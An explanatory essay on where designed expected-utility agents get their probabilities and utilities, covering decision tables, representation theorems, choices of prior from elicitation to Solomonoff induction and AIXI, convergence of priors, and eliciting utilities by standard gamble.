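# Where designed expected-utility agents get their probabilities and utilities

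## What must an expected-utility agent be given before it can choose?

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. For each action, an agent that follows the theory multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Economists use the theory to explain behavior such as the demand for insurance, philosophers debate it as an account of rational action, and computer scientists write programs that carry out the calculation. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces the idea to gambling. In their correspondence of 1654, Pascal and Fermat treated money as the quantity to maximize. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, partly because the same sum is worth less to someone who is already rich.

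An expected-utility agent needs probabilities and utilities before it can calculate which option to choose. A person usually has beliefs and desires to draw on, but a newly built machine has none until somebody supplies them. Such a machine is a designed agent, meaning that someone or something else set its starting probabilities, utilities and rules before it began to choose.

### Acts, states and outcomes

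The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* divides a decision problem into three parts. Acts are the options open to the agent. States are the outside circumstances that determine the result of each act. Outcomes are those results, described in enough detail to include everything that matters to the agent.

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a site. It can choose between two acts, taking a short route over a bridge or a long route that avoids the bridge. There are two possible states, since the bridge is either open or closed, and the robot will not find out which until it gets there. If the robot takes the short route, the parcel arrives early if the bridge is open, and the delivery fails if the bridge is closed. The long route gets the parcel there late but safely in either case.

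Two sets of numbers complete the problem. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how confident the agent is that a state obtains, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. A utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome. It need not be selfish, since it covers whatever moves the agent, from bodily cravings to moral principles. The expected utility of an act A, which leads to outcomes O₁ to Oₙ in states S₁ to Sₙ, is then

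EU(A) = P(S₁) × U(O₁) + P(S₂) × U(O₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ).

For the robot the numbers are these:

| | Bridge open (0.8) | Bridge closed (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| Long route | 7 | 7 | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 7 = 7 |

The short route has the higher expected utility, 8 compared with 7. The word "expected" is a little misleading, because the robot will never get 8 from the short route, only 10 or 0. If p is the probability that the bridge is closed, the short route's expected utility is 10 × (1 − p), which falls to 7 when p reaches 0.3. Above 0.3, the robot takes the long route.

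The 10, the 7 and the 0 are basic utilities, values that the robot gives to outcomes for their own sake. The 8 is a derived utility, which the robot calculates from the basic utilities and the probabilities.

### The rule cannot supply its own inputs

Suppose two designers build the same robot, but one enters 0.2 as the probability that the bridge is closed and the other enters 0.4. The first robot goes over the bridge and the second goes round, though both calculate correctly. The same thing happens if the designers agree on 0.2 but one of them gives the long route a utility of 9.

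The robot can't use the rule to choose its starting probability unless it already has one. Suppose it treats "start with 0.2" and "start with 0.4" as two further acts. Starting with 0.2 would send it over the bridge, and starting with 0.4 would send it by the long route. To compare them, it must calculate the expected utility of crossing the bridge, which requires a probability that the bridge is closed. If it already holds 0.2, starting with 0.2 scores 8 and starting with 0.4 scores 7. If it already holds 0.4, the scores are 6 and 7. In each case, the robot chooses the probability it already had. Utilities raise the same problem, because a robot deciding whether to value the long route at 7 or 9 needs a utility function to score the results of each choice.

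An agent that learns must still be given probabilities to start with, because conditionalization, the usual rule for taking in evidence, revises probabilities the agent already has. The probabilities it holds before a given piece of evidence are its prior, and the prior it starts with is its first prior.

*12.2 One-Off Decisions*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a fuller example of a robot that may slip and fall down some stairs. The robot chooses between a short way and a long way, and also whether to wear protective pads, which make an accident less severe but add weight. Its tables contain an accident probability of 0.2 for the short way and 0.01 for the long way, along with eight utilities between 0 and 100. From these the algorithm calculates that the robot should wear the pads and go the short way, with an expected utility of 83. Raising only the accident probability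 on the short way to 0.3 reverses both decisions, because the expected utility of that plan drops to 77, below the 79.2 for going the long way without pads. The algorithm must be given these tables before it can calculate a decision. Another section of the textbook, *1.6 Prototypical Applications*, lists a delivery robot's inputs, which include prior knowledge "provided by the agent designer" as well as goals and preferences about trade-offs.

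Besides the numbers, the designer also has to choose which possibilities the problem includes. The bridge problem has two columns, but a third could cover a bridge that is open but icy, and a fourth a flood on the long route. The statistician Leonard Savage used the term "grand world" for a decision problem that specifies every eventuality that might matter to the agent. No real agent can work through one. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that an agent may rationally use a coarser "small world" problem to the extent that it is justified in believing that the full problem would give the same answer. Thoma suggests that an agent might sometimes settle for an answer that is merely close enough, because finding it takes less deliberation.

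The decision rule is also an input. A robot that always picked the act with the least bad worst case would take the long route however safe the bridge was, since the long route's worst case is 7 and the bridge's is 0. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rejects that rule with the case of a farmer whose 100 sheep have drunk contaminated water. Without an antidote, all the sheep will die. With it, about one in a thousand still dies. The whole flock could die even if treated, so a farmer who looks only at worst cases has no reason to treat them.

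There is more than one version of expected utility. In the bridge example, the robot's route has no effect on whether the bridge is open. When acts and states are connected, the designer has to choose between weighting outcomes by what the act would cause and weighting them by what the act is evidence for. These methods can give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in the opaque box. Evidential decision theory, as its defenders usually apply it, recommends taking only the opaque box. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

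### What the representation theorems prove

A representation theorem proves that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. The two best-known ones both derive numbers from preferences, so they don't provide the missing numbers through mathematics alone.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given. Their agent has preferences among lotteries, which offer outcomes with stated probabilities. The preferences must be complete (the agent can compare any two lotteries) and transitive (if it prefers a to b and b to c, it prefers a to c). They must also satisfy continuity (for any three outcomes in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one) and independence (mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent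 prefers). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that for any such agent there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

An observer can work out the bridge robot's utilities from its choices alone. The observer offers it a choice between the late delivery for certain and a lottery between the early delivery and the failed one. As the chance of early delivery rises from 0 to 1, the robot switches from preferring the late delivery to preferring the lottery at a single point, in this case 0.7. *9.1 Preferences and Utility* proves that there is a single such point for any agent with complete and transitive preferences that always prefers a better chance of the better prize. If the observer sets the utility of the failed delivery at 0 and the early one at 10, the utility of the late one is 7.

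Savage's 1954 theorem is stronger. It starts from preferences among acts, without assuming any probabilities, and derives both a utility function and a unique probability function. Roughly, an observer infers the probabilities from the agent's preferences among bets. Suppose the robot is indifferent between winning a prize if the bridge is closed and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn is red. If two of the urn's ten balls are red, the robot's probability that the bridge is closed is 0.2. This stronger result requires the agent to have preferences over a very rich set of acts. For every outcome, the set must include an act that produces that outcome in every state. Thoma points out that this includes an act that makes the agent very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

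Neither theorem helps a designer whose machine has no preferences yet. Both start from an agent that already has preferences, and they accept any that satisfy the axioms, though people's often do not. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates this with pizza. Someone who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion will pay a penny to swap one slice for another and then, after two free swaps, be back with the original slice. That loss is a reason to give up circular preferences. But all six ways of ranking the three toppings without ties avoid it, and the argument gives no reason to choose one ranking over another. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, likewise finds that the theory requires consistency but gives no guidance about what is "worth it". He also observes that the theorems assume a being with preferences, and that a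 rock, for instance, has none.

### Scale and zero point

The theorems do show something about what a designer has to decide. The utilities they yield are fixed only up to a choice of unit and zero point, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling every utility in the bridge example and adding 5 turns 10, 7 and 0 into 25, 19 and 5. The short route now scores 21 and the long route 19, and the robot still switches at a closure probability of exactly 0.3. Squaring the original utilities instead gives 100, 49 and 0, and the robot then keeps to the bridge until the probability of closure passes 0.51.

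Changing the scale of the utilities doesn't change the ratios between their differences. The gap between early and late delivery is always three tenths of the gap between early and failed delivery, which is where the 0.3 comes from. It therefore makes sense to ask why the robot puts late delivery seven tenths of the way from failed to early delivery, but not why it values late delivery at 7 rather than 19, since that depends only on the scale. Once the designer has drawn up the table, the robot needs just two substantive numbers, the relative position of late delivery and the probability that the bridge is closed.

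### Two readings of the numbers

On the description reading, these probabilities and utilities summarize a pattern in preferences that the agent already has. On the stored-quantity reading, they are quantities in the agent that produce its preferences. Thoma calls the two views constructivist and realist. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls them behaviouristic and mentalistic, and notes that economists typically hold the behaviouristic view and philosophers the mentalistic one.

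Arbital illustrates the description reading with a hospital administrator named Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. If he succeeds, he will behave as if he had put a consistent price on a life, though he may never have thought of one. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has no options in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

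Preferences can leave much more open than that. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes several ways to assign different probabilities to an agent without changing its preferences. One of them lets the utility of an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs, which Savage's framework excludes. In the bridge example, this allows a second robot that stores a probability of 0.5 that the bridge is closed. This robot values the short route at 16 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, and the long route at 11.2 if the bridge is open and 2.8 if it is closed. Its expected utilities are 8 and 7, the same as before.

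On the description reading there is no real difference between these robots. An engineer would disagree. Suppose that she learns that the bridge is often under repair and overwrites the stored probability in both machines with 0.4. The original robot now scores the routes at 6 and 7 and goes round. The second robot scores them at 9.6 and 7.84 and heads for the bridge. (Storing 20 in place of 0.2, with the rest of the program adjusted to suit, would be a mere change of notation. The stored-quantity reading does not require any particular numeral in the memory.)

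The question of where an agent's probabilities and utilities come from is clearest on the stored-quantity reading, which is true of a robot built around tables like these because somebody built it that way. The numbers were in the robot before it made any choice, and they cause its choices, so its preferences can't explain them. One can ask separately where the probability came from and where the utilities came from.

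Suppose a robot has no probabilities in memory, only an instruction to take the bridge in dry weather and go round in wet. On the description reading, an observer who saw enough of its choices might still credit it with a prior, but asking where that prior came from amounts to asking why the designer wrote the instruction. Different pairs of probabilities and utilities can fit the same choices, so this question doesn't divide neatly into one about belief and one about value. The advice to maximize expected utility is also little help in building such a robot. As Thoma explains, an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms only has to act on them, and on this view an agent whose preferences violate them has no utility function to maximize.

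Philosophers disagree about which reading suits human beings. Okasha argues that the mentalistic view is better for describing how people choose but that normative work needs the behaviouristic one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists about preferences even when the aim is to explain choices in everyday psychological terms.

Starting points of either kind lead to two regresses that are easy to confuse. The regress of justification concerns reasons. Someone asks why the robot should start with 0.2, hears that the bridge was closed on one day in five last year, and asks why last year is any guide to this one. Any reason given for a prior, a utility or a rule can be questioned in the same way, whether or not the robot itself considers the matter. The regress of deliberation concerns procedure. Before the robot compares the routes,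 it has to settle how to compare them and how long to spend on it. If settling that is itself a decision, the robot needs a way to make it, and choosing that way seems to be another decision.

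## How can a designer choose the agent's first probabilities?

The designer of the bridge robot has to enter a probability that the bridge is closed, and the laws of probability do little to narrow the choice, since they allow both 0.2 and 0.4. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an encyclopedia article, gives a more extreme example, in which someone has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. If her prior was strange enough, she can follow the rules for handling evidence perfectly and end up less confident than before that the next raven will be black. *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, a blog post, points out that on some priors, everything a person has ever seen and read is strong evidence that John McCain won the 2008 US presidential election.

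The problem of the priors is the philosophical question of which prior probabilities are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, which roughly means any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians want further rules, mainly to keep out bias. A designer who agrees with the subjective Bayesians still has to choose among the coherent priors, because the machine needs particular numbers.

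### Asking people who know

The simplest method is to use what the designer, or someone better informed, already believes. Statisticians call the systematic version prior elicitation. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which an analyst questions an expert on the subject and turns her answers into a probability distribution. Experts who don't know probability theory find it hard to state a distribution directly, as *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (2023) points out, so analysts often ask indirect questions. One approach, which *elicito* (2025), a paper on elicitation software, calls predictive, is to ask about results the expert could observe. The site manager may have no opinion about the parameters of a statistical model, but she can say how many of the next thirty days she expects the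 bridge to be closed, and what number would surprise her. In the procedure of *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020), a computer then searches a family of priors for the one whose predictions best match such answers, and the analyst checks how well they match.

Bets are an older way to elicit a probability. If the manager would pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the bridge is closed tomorrow, her probability of closure is 0.2. Bets can also reveal incoherence. *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and its negation 0.30. She will pay $75 for a ticket on the claim and $30 for one on its negation, and since exactly one of them pays out $100, she loses $5 whatever happens. But a betting price can reflect more than belief, since a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a cheap ticket on something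 she is nearly sure of.

A designer can use a scoring rule to learn the manager's probability without a bet. Suppose she states a probability p that the bridge will be closed tomorrow, and receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if it is closed and p² if it is open. If she thinks the chance is 0.2, stating 0.2 gives her an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Stating 0.1 or 0.3 raises it to 0.17. If she cares only about keeping the expected penalty low, she does best by stating her actual probability, whatever it is.

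A scoring rule rewards honesty, but experts have biases, so an honest answer can still be a bad one. The manager's 0.2 came from her earlier opinions and experience, so the designer has borrowed a prior without finding out how she formed it. Borrowed priors can still work well. *Deriving Priors for Bayesian Prediction of Daily Response Propensity* (2019) reports a trial in which 20 managers of survey fieldwork estimated how often people in various groups would respond when called. The researchers converted the estimates into priors for a statistical model, and these compared well with priors from historical data and published studies. Few modelers elicit priors from experts, which Mikkola and colleagues attribute to methods that fit only particular models, software that is separate from the usual tools, and a shortage of convincing success stories.

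### Spreading probability evenly

If nobody knows anything relevant, the designer might use the principle of indifference, under which an agent gives two possibilities the same probability when its evidence supports neither more than the other. For example, an agent that knows only that a six-sided die is symmetrical gives each face a probability of 1/6.

The answer depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If the list has only "open" and "closed", the robot starts with a 0.5 probability that the bridge is closed. It takes the long route, as it does whenever that probability is above 0.3. Another designer, who knows exactly the same things about the bridge, lists "open and dry", "open and wet", "open and icy" and "closed", which lowers the probability of closure to 0.25. If the weather makes no difference to the delivery, the short route has an expected utility of 7.5, against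 7 for the long route, so the robot crosses the bridge.

With continuous quantities, there may be several equally natural ways to list the possibilities. *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simplified version of a paradox due to the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose we know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 cm long. If we divide the lengths into three intervals of 1 cm and give each the same probability, the probability that the sides are between 1 and 2 cm is 1/3. But the square's area is between 1 and 16 cm², and if we divide the areas into fifteen equally probable intervals of 1 cm², the probability that the area is between 1 and 4 cm² is 3/15, or 1/5. A square has sides between 1 and 2 cm exactly when its area is between 1 and 4 cm², so the principle of indifference has given one proposition two probabilities.

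The philosopher Roger White replies that the principle isn't at fault. Applying it requires a judgment that the evidence is evenly balanced, and in Bertrand's case at least one of the two judgments, about lengths or about areas, must be mistaken. That may save the principle, but it doesn't tell the designer which judgment to drop. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed looking for a prior that stays the same under a change of units or coordinates. For the square, the probability of an interval then depends on the ratio between its ends, so lengths of 1 to 2 cm and 2 to 4 cm each get a probability of 1/2. Areas of 1 to 4 and 4 to 16 cm² also get 1/2 each, which removes the contradiction. The designer still has to decide that this is the symmetry that matters. And if the sides could have any length from 0 to 4 cm, the method would fail, because the intervals 2 to 4, 1 to 2, ½ to 1 and so on would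 go on forever, and their equal probabilities couldn't add up to 1.

The economist John Maynard Keynes raised a further objection to the principle of indifference. One urn holds five white balls and five black ones, and another holds ten balls in an unknown mixture of the two colors. The principle gives a probability of 0.5 to drawing white from either urn, though the designer knows far more about the first. Some philosophers would represent the ignorance about the second urn by the whole interval from 0 to 1. An agent that multiplies utilities by probabilities needs a single number for each probability, so using an interval would require a different decision rule.

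### Maximum entropy

Indifference doesn't help when the designer has some information but not enough to fix the probabilities. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy covers such cases. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

A designer can choose the agent's first probabilities using the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. It is 0 when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The designer expresses what they know as constraints, then chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints. The rationale is that any other choice would add information the designer doesn't have.

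Take a die whose expected score is 4.5, where a fair die's would be 3.5. Many distributions fit. The die might show 4 half the time and 5 half the time, for instance, but nothing in the information excludes the other four faces, and the entropy of that distribution is only 0.69. Maximizing H under the two constraints (the probabilities add up to 1, and the average is 4.5) gives a distribution in which each face is more probable than the one before by a fixed factor. The factor that produces an average of 4.5 is about 1.45:

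| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy is now 1.61, compared with 1.79 for a fair die. Without the constraint on the average, the calculation returns 1/6 for every face.

So indifference is a special case of maximum entropy, which also depends on how the designer lists the outcomes. A designer who lists only "six" and "not six", and has no other information, gets a probability of 1/2 for a six. The designer also needs a source for the constraint. If 4.5 is the average of twenty rolls, it is only an estimate of the expected score, and a designer who enters it as exact overstates what is known. Keynes's complaint also applies to maximum entropy, because a designer who knows that the expected score is 3.5 gets the same six probabilities as one who knows nothing about the die.

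### Weighting programs by their length

With each of these methods, somebody has to list the possibilities first. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer could generate. The data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s, and the hypotheses are programs that print such strings. A program that is ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for every bit. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that would print it:

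M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out programs that only add unread bits to a shorter one. The agent calculates the probability that the next bit after x is 1 as M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) illustrates the idea with a string of ten zeros. Suppose that a program that prints zeros forever takes 10 bits, and one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes 20. Both fit the data, but the first has 1,024 times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, the probability of another zero would be 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. The prior thus gives more weight to simpler patterns, with simplicity measured by program length.

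The prior also limits how much worse Solomonoff's predictor can do than any rival that an L-bit program can run. A predictor's total penalty is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. M(x) includes the rival's probability for x, multiplied by a weight of at least 2^(−L). Taking logarithms shows that Solomonoff's total penalty can exceed the rival's by at most L bits, however long the string gets.

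No machine can run the full calculation, because it would have to find out what every possible program eventually prints. No other design could keep the guarantee and run on a real computer either. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast before each bit and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of no more than 0.5. The sequence follows a computable rule, but the predictor never learns it. So every predictor that a designer can install will fail on some regular patterns, and the choice of prior determines which ones.

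The prior also depends on the language the programs are written in, because the language affects their length. In the mathematical version, program length depends on the universal machine that runs the program, meaning a machine that can imitate every other. Neth contrasts a "natural" machine with a "gruesome" one, on which "ten zeros, then ones" has the shorter program. If the two program lengths in the example are swapped, the probability of another zero falls from 0.999 to 0.001.

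The standard reply is that the choice of universal machine makes only a bounded difference. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, and a translator c bits long changes no weight by more than a factor of 2^c. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in the field therefore treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one "Schelling point" machine, an obvious common choice, picked to keep the constants in the theorems small. Treating the choice as insignificant is reasonable for a theorem about endless data, but the choice can matter a lot for a robot that has seen ten bits, since a translator of only 100 bits allows a factor of about 10³⁰. Sterkenburg notes that for a given string,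 the ratio between the probabilities from two machines "can be literally anything".

### AIXI and its bad priors

Marcus Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent, AIXI, in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It has a prior over every computable environment, giving more weight to those that shorter programs can describe, and it picks the action with the highest expected total future reward. In an abstract reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Hutter called the result "a parameterless theory of universal Artificial Intelligence", which, if correct, would mean that designers don't have to choose a first prior.

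In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the choice of universal machine is a parameter that can do permanent damage when the agent acts. Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and build a trap environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs. They then choose a universal machine on which the trap has a very short program.

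If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the trap starts with ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, the two have probabilities of 10/11 and 1/11. AIXI then gets nothing with probability 10/11 if it departs from the policy, so departing has an expected value of at most 1/11, about 0.09. If the policy is to do nothing and has an expected value of 0.2, AIXI does nothing. Following the policy leaves its probabilities unchanged, because the trap and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations for an agent that obeys. AIXI could get the evidence that would correct its prior only by disobeying. It will do so only if the policy's expected value falls below about 0.09, and the designer can make that threshold as low as desired by giving the trap more weight.

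Some versions of AIXI therefore do about as badly as an agent can. Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on this measure. The measure itself depends on a choice of universal Turing machine, and with a suitable choice, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also describe a prior under which every policy is optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime, so its behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

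It is hard to say what is wrong with such a machine, even if nobody would pick it. One possible test is that a machine should need only a short translator to run a standard machine's programs, but the bad machine in the example passes with a translator of about 4 bits. Another is to require a short translator in the other direction as well, but this mostly excludes policies with long descriptions, and "do nothing" has a short one. Both tests also presuppose a standard machine. Markus Müller looked for a natural machine by asking which ones the others imitate most easily, but found that the calculation has no stable answer.

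Changing how the agent acts is more promising. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration, and an agent can escape a dogmatic prior by sometimes trying actions it doesn't expect to work well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were the real one. But to explore, BayesExp, a variant of AIXI that approaches the best possible average performance on any machine, has to take actions that by its own estimate are probably very harmful or dangerous.

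AIXI also needs more computing power than its world contains. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that a real agent is a small part of its environment and cannot store even one fully accurate model of it, let alone a prior over all such models.

### Learning the prior from similar problems

A designer with records from other sites can use them to choose the prior. Suppose that forty similar bridges were closed on 20% of days on average. That suggests starting at 0.2, and the variation between bridges helps determine how much new observations should change that figure. A beta distribution, a convenient prior for an unknown rate, has the same effect as adding imaginary past days to the record. The best-fitting prior might be equivalent to 10 imaginary days, 2 of them closed, if closure rates vary widely from bridge to bridge, or 100 days, 20 of them closed, if the rates are similar. Suppose the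 new bridge is then closed on 3 of its first 5 days. With the 10-day prior, the robot's probability of closure becomes (2 + 3) / (10 + 5), or 0.33, and it goes around. With the 100-day prior, the probability becomes 23/105, or 0.22, and the robot still takes the bridge.

Medical statisticians often borrow from earlier trials in this way. The designer still has to decide which bridges count as similar, and data from forty bridges don't show exactly how closure rates are spread. For a full calculation, the designer therefore also has to choose a prior over the possible priors, which statisticians call a hyperprior. Its influence shrinks as the number of bridges grows, but with only three or four bridges it may determine the result.

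*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) replaces the choice of a single universal machine with a hyperprior over all of them. Its predictor takes the weighted average of the machines' Solomonoff priors and uses a dataset of separate strings to shift weight toward the machines that predict them best. This average is itself a Solomonoff prior for some universal machine, so the extra level adds no new priors. Young says that the predictor depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine.

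The hierarchy adds a way to learn from a whole dataset. If the hyperprior gives the true source of the data a weight of w, the predictor's excess penalty over the entire dataset is less than −log₂ w. For a weight of 2^(−1000), the total is under 1,000 bits, which averages less than 100 bits per string for a dataset of ten strings and less than a thousandth of a bit per string for a million.

Young offers this as an idealized picture of how language models train, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) likewise treats such models as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor. The comparison has some experimental support. Young reports that Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of neural network on the output of a universal machine, and that Transformers, the design behind today's language models, predicted it best. Sterkenburg doubts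 that the comparison explains much, because any predictor that runs on a computer approximates Solomonoff's for some choice of machine. He discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, which found that neural networks with randomly drawn parameters tend to compute functions with short descriptions under a common compression method. He thinks this identifies one particular bias, and that the useful question is which kinds of data suit it. His objection seems right for a designer. Training a network on a large dataset gives it a prior, but that prior depends on the choice of network and data, and a robot trained on data from dry countries may underestimate the chance of ice.

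### When do different priors converge?

The choice may matter less than all this suggests, because evidence can bring different priors together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about this in 1962. It concerns two agents that start with different priors and conditionalize on the same evidence. Their priors must be mutually absolutely continuous, which means that any event with a positive probability on one has a positive probability on the other. Each agent can then be certain, by its own prior, that their opinions will merge, in the sense that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks toward zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the theorem in this form, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. If one agent starts by giving zero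 probability to something the other thinks possible, the two may never agree.

Solomonoff priors for different machines meet the condition, at least after some rescaling, so their defenders cite the theorem when critics question the choice of machine. Neth argues that this defense does not carry over to priors that an agent could use in practice. No computer can compute the exact priors, and the approximations it can compute do not always converge with one another.

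*Bayesian Epistemology* points out that even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agents are certain in advance that their probabilities will merge, which doesn't ensure that they will. The theorem also puts no limit on how long merging takes. Suppose two bridge robots start with priors worth 10 imaginary days each, one with 2 closed days and the other with 4, and the site office tells both every evening whether the bridge was open. Their probabilities that the bridge is closed begin at 0.2 and 0.4, so they disagree on the first morning, before any evidence is in. After n days they differ by 2 / (10 + n), which is 0.02 after 90 days. If the second robot's prior were instead worth 10,000 days, with 4,000 of them closed, it would still start at 0.4 and the theorem would still apply. But if the bridge is in fact closed one day in five, this robot's probability would take about 10,000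 days, or 27 years, to fall to 0.3, where crossing becomes worthwhile. A prior worth more days would take even longer, so no waiting time is enough for every prior that the theorem allows.

Without the evening report from the office, the robot that starts at 0.4 would take the long route, never see the bridge, and get no evidence that would change its probability. The two robots would no longer share their evidence, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them. The cautious robot would be in much the same position as AIXI with a dogmatic prior.

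Some early choices can't be corrected. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of open problems about idealized agents, describes two possible environments and two actions. In one environment, the first action leads permanently to a good state and the second to a bad one. In the other, the reverse is true. No method of learning can guarantee a good result in both, because by the time the agent learns which environment it is in, it can't leave the state it chose. If the robot might fall through a rotten bridge on its first delivery, only the prior and utilities it started with can keep it from crossing.

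## How can a designer choose the agent's basic utilities?

The designer of the bridge robot can look up how often the bridge was closed last year, but those records don't show how much worse a failed delivery is than a late one, because that depends on what somebody wants.

The designer can work out some utilities from others. A late parcel may be bad only because it annoys the customer, and an annoyed customer may be bad only because the firm loses business. But *Utilities* (2025), a chapter of course notes on decision-making and machine learning, points out that the designer must specify some utilities directly, just as an agent must start with some probabilities.

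### The standard gamble

The standard gamble measures a person's utilities with the same kind of lottery that an observer could use to work out the bridge robot's 7. Suppose the designer questions the site manager. She first ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: early delivery, late delivery, early delivery of a damaged parcel, and failed delivery. The designer again sets the best outcome at 10 and the worst at 0.

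For each outcome in between, the designer describes a lottery that yields early delivery with probability p and failed delivery with probability 1 − p. The manager looks for the value of p at which she would accept a swap in either direction between the lottery and the outcome. The utility of the outcome is then

u = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0.

If she settles on 0.7 for late delivery and 0.4 for a damaged parcel, their utilities are 7 and 4.

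The designer tests these answers by offering her a further choice, between late delivery for certain and a lottery between early delivery and a damaged parcel. If 10, 7 and 4 are right, she should be indifferent when each prize has a probability of 0.5, because 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If she instead needs a 0.7 chance of early delivery to be indifferent, late delivery would have a utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The robot scores the short route at 8, so it crosses if its table lists late delivery at 7 and goes round if it lists 8.2. At least one of her answers must be wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't show which. *Utilities* recommends that she review her judgments.

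### What copying loses

The manager has reasons for her 7. Perhaps most customers are happy to wait an hour. The 7 is therefore a derived utility for her, and she would lower it if the customers started closing at noon. Once the designer copies it into the robot, it becomes a basic utility, and the robot goes on valuing late delivery at 7 whatever the customers do. The designer could instead give the robot a utility for satisfied customers, along with the probability that a late parcel satisfies them. The robot could then recalculate the utility of late delivery when the opening hours change. But the designer would have copied the utility of a satisfied customer from somebody too, and that person may also have had reasons for it.

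Her answers also depend on what she assumes has already happened. *Utilities* describes a gambler for whom losing a dollar on the first toss of a coin has a utility of −1, but losing another on the second toss has a utility of −1.1. Similarly, a second failed delivery to one customer may be worse than the first. A table with a single entry for failure omits this difference, so the designer would have to list the two failures as different outcomes to include it.

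Another thing that can go missing is whose situation the numbers suit. The chapter suggests a formula for the utility of winning x dollars,

U(x) = C × ln((C + x) / C),

where C is the person's capital and a loss counts as a negative win. Consider a coin toss that pays $11,000 on tails and costs $10,000 on heads. The average gain is $500. For someone with $20,000, though, the utilities are about 8,765 and −13,863, so the expected utility is −2,549 and she should refuse. For a firm with $1 million, the same formula gives about 10,940 and −10,050, an expected utility of about 445, and the firm should accept. A manager who answers with her own savings in mind would give the firm a machine that turns down good bets.

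The designer may also be unsure of her answer. If she thinks 6 and 8 are equally likely to be the right utility for late delivery, their average, 7, is the correct number to use in a single decision. But a robot that stores only the 7 can't later find out whether 6 or 8 was right, while a robot that learned its utilities might.

### Utilities and rewards

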